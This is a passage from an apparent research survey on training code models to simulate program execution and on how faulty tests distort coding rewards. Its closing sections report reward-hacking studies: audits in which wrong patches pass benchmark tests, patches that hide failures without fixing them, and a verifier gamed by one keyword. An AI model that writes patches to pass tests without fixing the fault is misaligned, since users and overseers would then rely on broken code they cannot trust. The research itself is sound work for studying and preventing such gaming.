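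The finished model scored 87.7% on CRUXEval output prediction when it wrote a full trace, using 497 tokens on average. When it reasoned freely in words, it scored 94.3% with 1,164 tokens. Before reinforcement learning, traces were more accurate, at 87.3% compared with 83.3% for reasoning in words. Reinforcement learning on contest, mathematics and software tasks made the model much more accurate when it reasoned in words, but barely changed its accuracy when it wrote traces.

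The model scored only 58.1% when it had to skip the steps and give the return value at once in the trace format. Beck and colleagues raised that score to 77.9% by fine-tuning the model to follow debugger commands, such as "step over this call" or "run until this function returns". Accuracy fell as the commands skipped more of the run. Most of the remaining errors were in variable values, and the model usually predicted correctly which line would run next.

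### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Reinforcement learning also works on execution questions, because the interpreter can check every answer. For *CodeReasoner*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025) first read 50 wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CRUXEval. In 47, the model interpreted the code correctly but made a mistake while simulating it. In one case, it correctly explained that a loop runs only while a string contains the letter "a", then wrongly treated "biec" as containing one.

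They built short practice programs around Python's built-in types and methods, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on a stronger model's explanations of what those programs do. They then applied GRPO, with a reward of 2 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including an answer that exceeded the length limit. (GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so a reward of 2 has the same effect as a reward of 1.)

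Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together raised the model's CRUXEval output score from 61.0% to 85.6%. Fine-tuning alone reached 75.1%, and reinforcement learning alone reached 65.5%. On the reverse task, finding an input that produces a given output, fine-tuning alone lowered the score from 66.0% to 45.6% because the model often reasoned in circles. With both stages, the model scored 86.3% on this task.

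This reward ignores the steps in between, so a model can make a mistake halfway and still earn full reward if the final answer comes out right. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, use the trace to write further questions. For `median`, these could ask for the value and type of m after the first line, or for the statement that runs next. The reward is

R = 2[(1 − α)R_final + αR_steps],

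where R_final is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, R_steps is the fraction of up to ten trace questions the model gets right, and α is 0.5. If the model answers three questions correctly out of three but says that `median([5, 1, 3])` returns 3, it earns 1. If it gives the correct output but answers only one question correctly, it earns about 1.33.

The starting model was again Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Its average over seven measures of execution reasoning rose from 60.8 to 80.8, compared with 76.3 when the same fine-tuning was followed by rewards for final answers alone. The extra questions mainly taught the model to answer questions of the same kind, since nearly all of the 4.5-point advantage came from predicting the next line and predicting variables partway through, both of which it had practised. CRUXEval output prediction rose only from 83.5% to 85.6%, and input prediction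 fell from 84.3% to 81.0%.

*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks the model's predictions at intermediate points in its answer. GPT-4o adds print statements to the program after important assignments and before each return. In `median`, one such statement would print `m` after the first line. The model reasons up to each print statement, writes what it will print, and continues. Each correct prediction earns a reward of 1, and so does the correct final answer.

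Their version of GRPO gives each prediction its own advantage:

Aᵢ = Aᵢ^group + 0.3 · rᵢ · (1 + the average of the later step rewards).

Here rᵢ is the reward for step i, and Aᵢ^group compares it with the reward for the same step in the other rollouts. A correct step gets an extra 0.6 if all the later steps are correct and 0.3 if none are. It gets this extra credit even when every rollout gets the step right and an ordinary GRPO advantage would be zero.

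StepCodeReasoner reached 91.6% on CRUXEval output prediction and got 80.7% of the intermediate values right. CodeReasoner's model got 85.6% of its final answers right but only 63.5% of the intermediate values, so many of its correct answers must have followed a wrong step. CodeReasoner had never practised predicting print statements, but this seems to explain little of the gap, because a model with StepCodeReasoner's fine-tuning and rewards for final answers alone got only 66.3% of the intermediate values right.

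StepCodeReasoner's advantage depends on having the print statements at test time. Without them, its average for CRUXEval input and output prediction falls from 91.1% to 84.8%, slightly below CodeReasoner's 86.0%. Wang and colleagues take the 84.8% as a sign that the model has learned how programs run. The comparison with CodeReasoner suggests, more narrowly, that the step rewards taught the model to use the print statements well. The print statements are also limited, since the method puts none inside loops and drops training programs that print more than ten lines.

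All three methods started from the same model, and their effect on writing code was small:

| Method | What earns a reward | CRUXEval output | Average on code-writing benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReasoner | final answer | 85.6% | 62.6, against 63.4 for the starting model |
| ExecVerify | final answer and trace questions | 85.6% | 57.1, against 53.9 without the execution stage |
| StepCodeReasoner | final answer and each printed value | 91.6% | 64.8, against 63.4 for the starting model |

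The CodeReasoner and StepCodeReasoner averages cover the same three benchmarks and can be compared directly. ExecVerify's average covers a wider set, so it cannot be compared with the other two. Both models in the ExecVerify row were also trained with reinforcement learning on unit tests, with pass rate as the reward. When the execution stage rewarded only final answers, the average was 54.9, so the trace questions appear to add about two points.

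### Long traces and strings

*Debugging code world models*, by Babak Rahmani, examines where the Code World Model's traces go wrong. The model simulated programs from CRUXEval and HumanEval line by line, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

Some traces exceeded the length limit. A loop over a long string can produce a record for every character, and a loop that changes the list it is reading may never end. Such overruns made up 0.8% of all cases on CRUXEval and 4.1% on HumanEval, where they were almost half of the failures.

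Most of the other errors involved strings. On CRUXEval, 46% of the correct outputs are strings, but string outputs accounted for 73% of the errors that were not due to truncation. On HumanEval the figures were 17% and 44%. Typical mistakes involved splitting a string at a separator, trimming characters from its end or taking a slice.

Rahmani blames tokenization, because the same characters can end up in different tokens depending on their neighbours. For example, the separator "-." is a single token on its own, but that token does not occur in the token sequence for "a-.-.b". A model asked to split "a-.-.b" at "-." therefore cannot find the separator by matching its token.

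A test with chains of functions supports the focus on strings. For numbers, lists, sets and four other kinds of data, the model was right on all 70 chains of five functions. For strings, Rahmani kept only functions that the model handled well individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. Accuracy fell to 75% on chains of two and 25% on chains of five. If errors were independent, about 79% of the five-function chains would have been correct, so each step must make the next one harder. Perhaps the functions produce increasingly odd strings, with odder tokens.

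The experiment did not change the tokenizer, so tokenization remains the likely but unproven cause. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also found that string indexing and simple string methods caused most of their models' errors on CRUXEval, but their models use the same Llama 3 tokenizer as the Code World Model.

Rewriting the failed programs to put each intermediate value on its own line raised the CRUXEval score from 85.0% to 90.4%, but added only three to five points on the string chains. It also makes traces longer, so they can again exceed the length limit.

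### Invented commands

A trace can also fail because the model loses its place in the program. Rahmani tested this with programs of 8 to 128 lines, in which each line shuffles the values of five variables, such as `a, b, c, d, e = b, a, c, e, d`. Each step is easy, and the model wrote out the full state after every one, but its accuracy still collapsed beyond 64 steps.

The model usually failed because it wrote the wrong command. It has to copy the next line of the program before predicting the next state, and it sometimes wrote a shuffle that was not in the program. Every later state was then wrong, even if the model applied the invented command correctly.

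When Rahmani inserted the true command at each step and had the model predict only the states, accuracy was still about 90% after 128 steps, an error rate of less than one in a thousand per step. The model could therefore keep track of the variables over a long run, but not of its position among many similar lines. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues recorded thousands of correct steps on functions that were short loops, where there were few lines to confuse.

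An ordinary script can easily supply the true command in a program without branches by reading out the lines in order, but when the program has branches, the next line depends on the values the model has just predicted.

### How far current models can simulate a program

Large general-purpose models now simulate short runs well. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, from October 2026, tests them without tools on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. For each program, the model predicts the final output for two inputs, one that gives a short run and one that gives a longer run. It also predicts the values of several variables during and just after a loop in the longer run. The table gives the percentage correct with reasoning set to high.

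| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

With reasoning at its lowest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol got 46.2% of the short runs and 7.8% of the states inside loops right. The steps a model writes before its answer matter as much here as they did for Llama 3.1 8B.

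Longer runs are harder to predict, even when the code is identical. Across 2,397 pairs of Python predictions, switching to the longer input made 528 correct answers wrong and 147 wrong answers correct. The longer inputs also involve larger numbers and different branches, so length may not be the only reason.

The final output is sometimes easier to predict than the values of variables partway through the run, because a model can find the output without simulating the run. For example, one program processes a string of 1,002 alternating zeros and ones and adds to a total after each character. A model could use the pattern to calculate the final total, 251,502, with a formula. To predict the variables partway through, it also has to work out the program's exact state after 501 characters.

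The hardest cases run one routine from NetworkX, a Python graph library, on 30 different inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of these 120 questions correctly, and no other model or setting got any right.

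## Whether learning to predict execution improves the code models write

Training on traces makes a model much better at working out what a program does, but does not necessarily make it write better programs. Some improvement seems plausible, since a programmer who can follow code line by line makes fewer mistakes. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, a paper from a group at Meta, tested both abilities. It fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on reasoning data, with and without traces rewritten as prose, and kept the amount of training the same. The table gives the percentage correct.

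| Test | 3B, no traces | 3B, traces | 7B, no traces | 7B, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval (predicting output) | 37.5 | 68.0 | 48.5 | 75.5 |
| MBPP (writing code) | 52.2 | 52.4 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| HumanEval+ (writing code) | 54.3 | 53.7 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 19.5 | 20.3 | 41.4 | 41.3 |

Training on traces raised output-prediction scores by at least 27 points but changed every code-writing score by less than one point. CodeReasoner showed the same pattern after reinforcement learning on questions about execution. The claim that learning to predict execution improves the code models write therefore needs separate evidence.

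### Traces as debugging information

An encouraging early result came from Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024), in *NExT*. They trained Google's PaLM 2-L to repair short Python programs, using explanations that the model wrote itself:

1. The model reads a faulty program, its tests and a recorded trace, which appears as comments in the code. It then writes an explanation of the bug and a corrected program. It makes 32 attempts at each problem, or 96 in the first round.
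2. The trainer runs the tests and keeps only the attempts whose corrected program passes all of them.
3. The trainer fine-tunes the original model on up to three successful attempts per problem, and the new model starts the next round.

Ni and colleagues ran ten rounds of training on hard problems from a set of 10,047 repair tasks built from wrong solutions to MBPP problems. On 1,468 other tasks, the share of bugs the model fixed at the first attempt rose by 26.1 points. For HumanEvalFix-Plus, a set of 164 faulty programs the model had not trained on, the abstract reports a gain of 14.3 points, but the results table shows a rise of 10.3 points, from 32.2% to 42.5%.

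Most of the improvement on the MBPP tasks came from the self-training rather than the traces, as a control without traces showed.

| Model | Fix rate with traces in the prompt | Fix rate without |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L before training | 23.2% | 19.0% |
| Self-trained with traces | 49.3% | 40.8% |
| Self-trained without traces | not tested | 44.1% |

Traces account for about five points, and only when they are in the prompt. Without traces in the prompt, the model trained on them did worse than the model trained without them. This comparison slightly disadvantages the first model, which was not trained to work without traces, but it gives no sign that training on traces has a lasting benefit.

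A model can still benefit greatly from reading a real trace. When Ni and colleagues trained models to write the fix directly, with no explanation, the version with traces repaired 44.5% of the programs in HumanEvalFix-Plus and the version without them repaired 31.4%. The MBPP fix rates are probably all too high, because the model was shown the tests used to score it and some of its fixes passed only those tests.

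NExT is evidence that execution records help with debugging. Its model did not have to predict traces, so it does not test whether a model that can predict execution writes better code.

### Prediction combined with test rewards

Jiang and colleagues simultaneously trained a model to write code and to predict its execution. In their method, CodeRL+, the model writes solutions to 27,000 programming problems and receives a binary reward from tests. The method reuses failed programs as prediction exercises, in which the model must give the final value of each variable.

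These exercises make up about 40% of each batch after the first few updates. They need no extra data, and they change as the model's mistakes change.

Jiang and colleagues mainly compare against GRPO on the tests alone, with the same settings and number of updates. They also include three methods that train only on questions about what code does. Every model below starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The middle column gives the average across HumanEval, LeetCode problems and LiveCodeBench.

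| Training | Writing code | Predicting output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 60.8 |
| CODEI/O (prediction only, fine-tuning) | 51.6 | 57.2 |
| CodeReasoner (prediction only, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 57.7 | 78.5 |
| CodeBoost (prediction only, reinforcement learning) | 58.4 | 67.2 |
| GRPO on tests | 60.9 | 66.0 |
| CodeRL+ | 63.7 | 85.0 |

CodeReasoner improved by almost 18 points at predicting execution but did not improve at writing code. CodeRL+ scored 2.8 points higher than GRPO at writing code, which is the best evidence that practice at prediction can improve the code a model writes. The effect is modest, and the 3.7-point gain on HumanEval amounts to six problems.

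The gains were much larger in four other comparisons. They were 11.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 9.9 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. With the 7-billion-parameter model, they were 7.4 points when PPO replaced GRPO and 7.1 with REINFORCE++, another reinforcement learning algorithm. But in all four cases, training on tests alone had not raised the average score above the starting model's, and it cut Llama's HumanEval score from 68.9% to 59.8%. In these cases, the prediction exercises may have helped mainly by stabilizing training that was going badly, and some other extra task might have done the same.

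The content of the exercises also seems to matter. The method did worse when the exercises asked only for the program's output, and when the trainer prepared them in advance instead of taking them from the model's latest failures. Jiang and colleagues fitted linear regressions to the model's activations as it wrote HumanEval solutions. The regressions recovered the variables' run-time values more accurately after CodeRL+ than after GRPO. The activations therefore contain more information about execution after CodeRL+, but it is unknown whether the model uses that information to choose the next line.

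### Traces in fine-tuning and mid-training

In *Do Code Semantics Help?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of writing traces, including NExT's comments and two versions of line-by-line prose. They matched wrong solutions to APPS problems with similar correct ones and traced each wrong program on a test it failed. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to repair the programs with the trace in the prompt, and afterward fine-tuned them on other coding data. A control used the same repairs without traces.

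One study concluded that execution traces have limited value. It tested three models on three code-writing benchmarks, and in seven of the nine cases the best score came from a version of the model without trace training.

That count is weaker evidence about traces than it appears. The base model, with no fine-tuning, won five of the seven cases, and a model fine-tuned only to write code won the other two. The control never came first. The repair training itself did a lot of damage. In the control, Gemma's score on easy LiveCodeBench problems fell from 32.8% to 6.7%. The models trained with traces scored higher than the control in 31 of 45 code-writing comparisons.

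However, the advantage disappeared with LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. With the larger of two LoRA settings, the damage was much smaller, and traces beat the control in only 15 of 45 comparisons. Wang and colleagues therefore seem right that traces did not reliably help in this kind of training.

Their experiment still provides little evidence about whether better prediction leads to better code, because training on traces hardly improved prediction. On CRUXEval output prediction, the trace-trained models scored between 2.4 points below the control and 4.0 points above it.

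Meta's test for *CWM* avoids this weakness. The team pre-trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, then mid-trained copies of it on another trillion tokens, with different data for each copy. They then fine-tuned all the copies in a similar way, without reinforcement learning. They measured the CRUXEval scores before fine-tuning and the SWE-bench scores after it.

| Data added in mid-training | CRUXEval output | CRUXEval input | SWE-bench Verified |
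|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three kinds | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| GitHub pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Training on execution traces raised the model's output prediction score by 29 points, but changed its score on SWE-bench, which tests repairing software projects, by the equivalent of only one task in 500. It also barely changed the probability that the model gave to the correct patches.

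The 3.7-point gain in the last row could come from copying good actions, from learning what commands return, or from both. The recorded sessions contain both the agent's commands and its environment's replies, such as test output, and the team trained the model to predict about half of those replies. The row therefore does not show that imitation works where prediction fails.

The team did not test the copies on writing single functions or train them with reinforcement learning, the stage in which CodeRL+ made its gains.

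### Simulating the tests

A model that predicts execution well could also check its own programs by predicting what they will print on the public tests and comparing the predictions with the expected output. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* is mostly about this idea.

After the fine-tuning on prose traces, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train on two tasks at once, solving about 12,200 contest problems and predicting the output of contest programs. The prediction task used about 143,000 program-input pairs and gave a reward of 1 or −1. The main model started from a version of Meta's Code World Model that Meta had not yet post-trained. After the reinforcement learning, it correctly predicted the output of its own programs 80.2% and 86.5% of the time on two benchmarks, compared with 57.7% and 68.6% for the version that Meta released.

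The model can use its predictions in two ways. To select a program, it writes several candidates, simulates each one on the public tests, and submits the one it expects to pass the most. To repair a program, it goes through a loop:

1. The model writes a program.
2. In a separate prompt for each public test, it reads the program and the input and predicts the output. The prompt leaves out the expected output, so the model cannot simply copy it.
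3. In another prompt, it reads the problem, the program, and the expected and predicted outputs. It either submits the program or writes a new one and returns to step 2.

In one problem, the model had to write a program that decides whether a typist could produce a given word by pressing Backspace in place of some letters. Its first program did not account for pressing Backspace when nothing had been typed. The model predicted that this program would output "NO" for every case in the public test, saw that two answers should have been "YES", and found what it had missed. It then corrected the program, simulated the new version, predicted the right answers, and submitted the program.

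The repair loop resembles RLEF, but during testing it uses predictions instead of real execution results. The researchers trained it with real results, having seen no noticeable difference when they switched to predictions during training. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. In the last two rows, the model could write up to ten programs but submitted only one.

| Method | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
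|---|---|---|
| Code World Model as released | 49.0 | 57.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on contest problems, one program | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Repair with predicted outputs | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Repair with real execution | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Simulated feedback gave about half the benefit of real feedback, and the gain came entirely from the repairs. On CodeContests, 57.8% of first drafts were correct, three percentage points less than for programs from ordinary reinforcement learning. The repair loop then turned 10.4% of all attempts from wrong to right and 5.0% from right to wrong, for a final accuracy of 63.2%. Training on prediction had therefore not improved the first drafts, but it may not have made them worse either, since the chance to repair a program later can itself weaken first drafts.

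Repair also takes more computation than writing one program. The model used 3.33 turns on average, plus the simulations. With a limit of three turns, it solved 61.5% of the CodeContests problems, less than a percentage point above ordinary reinforcement learning.

Selection did better than repair when both could use up to ten programs. Its gain over a single program was 2 to 8 points according to the results section, but up to 5.5 according to the introduction. The researchers suspect that the repairing model keeps patching one approach when it should try another. Either method has many failures to catch, because models often submit programs that fail the tests printed in the problem statement. Qwen3-32B passed all of these public tests on only 56.3% of CodeContests problems at the first attempt, but on 79.0% within ten attempts.

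Without the training, the loop lowered the scores of both models tested. Qwen3-32B lost 10.6 points on CodeContests and 20.1 on LiveCodeBench, and the released Code World Model lost 4.8 and 7.4. Both models mispredicted outputs and tended to ignore the feedback.

Models have little practical reason to simulate execution on contest problems, because running a few public tests takes little compute and gives better results. The researchers intend simulation for programs that are hard to install or slow to run, such as machine learning experiments that take hours. But their results cover only single-file contest programs, and they say simulation's main weakness is heavy calculation. Models also predict long runs least accurately, so simulation is likely to be weakest where it would save the most time.

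### Why the results disagree

Model size does not explain why learning to predict execution helped in some studies but not others. CodeRL+ improved code writing in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, while training on execution traces did not improve Meta's 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench. Size probably does affect how well one model can both write and check programs. When models chose among their own programs without running them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell further short of selection by real execution than the larger Code World Model did. Using a separate copy of the Qwen model, trained only to predict outputs, narrowed the gap.

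**The amount of data** explains differences in prediction but not in writing. Wang and colleagues used about 20 to 33 million tokens of repair data with traces, and prediction hardly improved. Meta's trace collection is much larger, and the prose-trace models were trained on 65 billion tokens in total, though not all of them were traces. Both improved prediction by about 30 points, but their code-writing or repair scores stayed flat. CodeRL+ got its gain in code writing from the failed solutions to 27,000 problems.

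**Writing a trace instead of reading one** helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others. Wang and colleagues also trained versions of their models to write the prose trace themselves instead of reading it in the prompt. With full fine-tuning, these versions did better on easy LiveCodeBench problems in all six comparisons, by 1 to 14 points. On MBPP and on BigCodeBench, which tests the use of software libraries, they did worse in five of six.

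Traces in the prompt do not reliably help either. Wang and colleagues gave them to seven models during repeated debugging and when choosing among candidate programs, and the traces did not help in 36 of 56 comparisons. A separate repair test showed gains in 98 of 112 cases, but the models with traces had several rounds and the baseline had a single attempt.

The type of task may partly explain why the results differ. All the gains from learning to predict execution come from short, self-contained programs. The clearest failure comes from whole software projects, where an agent can run the code and has less need to predict what it will do. But models trained on prose traces showed no gain on short functions either, so the type of task cannot explain all the results.

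**The training stage** fits the results best, provided that the same stage also rewards writing code. Fine-tuning and mid-training on traces improved only prediction. Reinforcement learning on prediction alone, as in CodeReasoner and CodeBoost, improved writing little or not at all. Writing improved when the model practised both skills in the same run, as in CodeRL+, or when it had learned to act on feedback about its own programs, as in the repair loop. ExecVerify's advantage of about two points also came from a model that later trained on unit tests.

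This explanation rests on a few comparisons, and the most direct experiment is still missing. Researchers would need to take two models that differ only in whether their mid-training included traces, give both the same reinforcement learning on tests, and compare the programs they write. Meta's ablation compared such a pair, but only before reinforcement learning.

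## When tests give the wrong verdict

Whatever a model learns from traces, its reward for writing code still comes from tests, and tests can be wrong in two ways.

### Both errors on the median function

If the suite had only the first two tests from the opening section, [1, 2, 3] and [3], the faulty `median` would get full reward, and training would make the model more likely to leave out the sort again. A wrong solution that passes the tests is called a false positive.

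A false negative is a correct solution that the tests reject. Suppose the request is just "return the middle value of the list", and one test expects 2 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. A program that averages the two middle values returns 2.5 and fails. But the request doesn't specify how to handle lists of even length, and a programmer could reasonably return the lower middle value, the upper one or their average. Python's standard library has a separate function for each.

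False positives come from tests that check too little, and false negatives come from tests that check something the request left open. A single suite can produce both. Suppose the request is for a median function, and the only tests require 2 for [1, 2, 3] and 2 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. The suite accepts a program that picks the lower middle item without sorting, and rejects one that sorts the list and correctly averages the two middle items.

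### Why tests cannot prove a program correct

More tests catch more wrong programs, but no finite number catches them all. If a test suite for `median` doesn't include the list [8, 6, 7], adding a line that returns 0 for that list makes a correct program wrong, but it still passes every test. Every suite leaves out infinitely many lists, so it accepts infinitely many wrong programs. Most of these are too contrived for a model to write, so in training the tests mainly need to catch the mistakes that the model does make.

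Automatic analysis of the code cannot fully replace tests either. *The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program computes what it should. People can still prove particular programs correct, but a proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and "return the middle value" is not exact. Gupta and Joshi (2026) make a similar point about the proof checker Lean in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

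Extra inputs also do not help if the test does not check the faulty behavior. A `median` function that calls `xs.sort()` returns the right number but reorders the caller's list, and a test that checks only the returned number cannot detect this.

*RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) tests patches to robot software by compiling each one and driving a simulated robot with it. Tuzikov wrote 11 patches that hid a failure without repairing the fault, and the benchmark accepted all 11. A better statistical comparison of recordings of the same runs rejected 4 of them and none of 5 correct fixes. A stricter setting rejected 7 but also rejected one correct fix. The remaining 4 faulty patches passed under every rule that Tuzikov tried.

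### How many rewarded programs are correct

The effect of false positives depends on how often the model is right. Let p be the model's true solve rate on a problem, α the chance that the tests accept a wrong program, and β the chance that they reject a correct one. Out of all attempts, a share p(1 − β) are correct and pass, and a share (1 − p)α are wrong and pass. The share of rewarded programs that are correct is therefore

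p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α).

Suppose α is 5%, β is 0 and the model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, all 50 correct programs pass, along with about 48 of the 950 wrong ones. About 51% of the rewarded programs are then correct. If it solves the problem half the time, 500 correct programs and 25 wrong ones pass, so about 95% of the rewarded programs are correct.

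| True solve rate | Correct share of rewarded programs (α = 5%, β = 0) | Same, with β = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 9% |
| 5% | 51% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% | 71% |
| 50% | 95% | 91% |
| 80% | 99% | 98% |

Test errors matter most on hard problems, where models write many wrong programs for each correct one. Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by (1 − β)/α, which is 20 here, so starting odds of 1 to 19 become 20 to 19, barely better than even.

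The formula uses a single α for all problems and all wrong programs. Real test suites vary widely, and audits with different sampling methods measure different things.

### Wrong patches that pass

The EvalPlus project of 2023, an early large check of benchmark tests, produced HumanEval+ and MBPP+. It gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. Gupta and Joshi report that scores then fell by up to 28.9%, and that 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions contained errors.

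Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, did something similar for SWE-bench Verified. They collected all 11,041 patches that had passed the tests from the 30 highest-ranked agents on its leaderboard at the end of 2025. GPT-5 then wrote new tests for the code that each reference fix affects. It also wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the tests, and more tests to catch them.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place. In one task, the patched code had to send a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail on a numeric password.

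New tests can be wrong too. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that the new tests for 53 of them required details specific to the reference fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the figures above. Even excluding those 53 tasks, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches.

The 19.78% is the share of passing patches that are wrong, which differs from α. To estimate α, we divide the number of wrong patches that passed by the total number of wrong patches. Out of every 100 tasks, the top agent passed the original tests on about 79 and the stronger tests on about 62. If the stronger tests are right, it wrote about 38 wrong patches and the original tests accepted 17 of them, so α is about 44% for this agent, far above the 5% in the table. Strong agents' wrong patches are often nearly right, which probably makes them hard to catch.

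Harder tasks do not have better tests. Yu and colleagues also sampled 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro that at least one agent had passed. The agents' scores on these tasks fell by 16.46 points on average, compared with 14.56 on SWE-bench Verified.

Other audits check whether an attacker can get a wrong patch past a task's tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found such patches for 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and for 57.8% with a stronger attacker. These figures depend on how hard the attacker tries, so they measure how weak the tests are rather than how often a model in training benefits from that weakness. The audit also examined 873 sessions from an open coding agent's training data and classified 6.9% as wrong fixes that had passed the tests.

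Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, looked for the same weakness in three large training collections: R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. They started with 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the old code and passed on the reference fix. An auditing agent wrote plausible but wrong patches and scored them with the same program that gives rewards in training. A wrong patch earned full reward on 5,351 of the tasks (30%).

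### Correct patches that fail

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked for the opposite error. The audit covered the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked every problem they reported. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the description did not specify. One test for the Python tool Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not include. For example, a developer had fixed three problems in one function of the mathematics library SymPy. The task describes only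 one of them, but the tests cover all three.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones a model often failed. Faulty tests are one cause of failure, so they are likely to be more common among these tasks than in the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks found number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still high given that three experts had already reviewed every task.

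Tests like these favour a model that remembers the original fix. One task from the web framework Django required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro began with all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%). The estimate of about 30% lies between these figures. It may be too low, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

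Models can pass some broken tasks. By the time of the audit, the best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so if 30% are broken, some of those passes must be on broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that are too weak rather than too strict, and the engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases, a model may guess the missing detail.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang and colleagues audited the tests in SWE-Gym. They had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge every check in the tests that should fail before a fix and pass after it. When either model suspected that a check was too strict, each model wrote a different fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. The researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected a fix that the model considered a reasonable reading of the issue.

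By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had tests that reject correct fixes. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements without seeing the models' verdicts, and in 33 cases both agreed that the issue and the code did not establish the requirement. The models therefore probably reported somewhat too many errors. But when the researchers added the missing requirement to an issue, the model succeeded an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.

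The errors were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes for 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

### Random errors and repeated errors

The formula shows how much of the reward goes to correct programs, but a reward given to a wrong program does not always do lasting harm. A correct program receives a reward with probability 1 − β and a wrong one with probability α. The difference is

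J = 1 − α − β.

GRPO compares each program's reward with the average of its group, so J determines how strongly the average update favours correct programs (before GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards). With α = 5% and β = 0, J is 0.95 at any solve rate. At a solve rate of 5%, almost half of the rewarded programs are wrong, yet the average update is only 5% weaker than with perfect tests. If the errors are random, any given wrong program is penalized far more often than it is rewarded, so its chance rewards average out.

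*Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops this into a theory in which errors only slow learning as long as J is above zero. At zero, the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to write wrong programs. Experiments with random errors on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero. Slower learning can still lower the final score when training has a fixed budget. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, the model's final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

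Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MBPP with random errors in the reward. At error rates up to 20%, the model's average score late in training was within one point of its score when trained with error-free rewards, and at 30% within about two points. The confidence intervals include larger losses.

Real test suites make systematic errors rather than random ones. On every run, the suite with two tests accepts the unsorted `median` and rejects a function that always returns 0. A model that tends to forget the sort is therefore consistently rewarded for the mistake, and the errors do not average out.

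*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) added consistent errors of this kind to the verifier in a simple, controlled task. Some only delayed learning, some stopped it early, and some ruined the model. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Neither the total error rate nor J reliably predicted the outcome. It depended on whether the model could learn to produce whatever triggered the error. (Models that deliberately exploit their tests are a separate problem.)

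### Training on leaky tests

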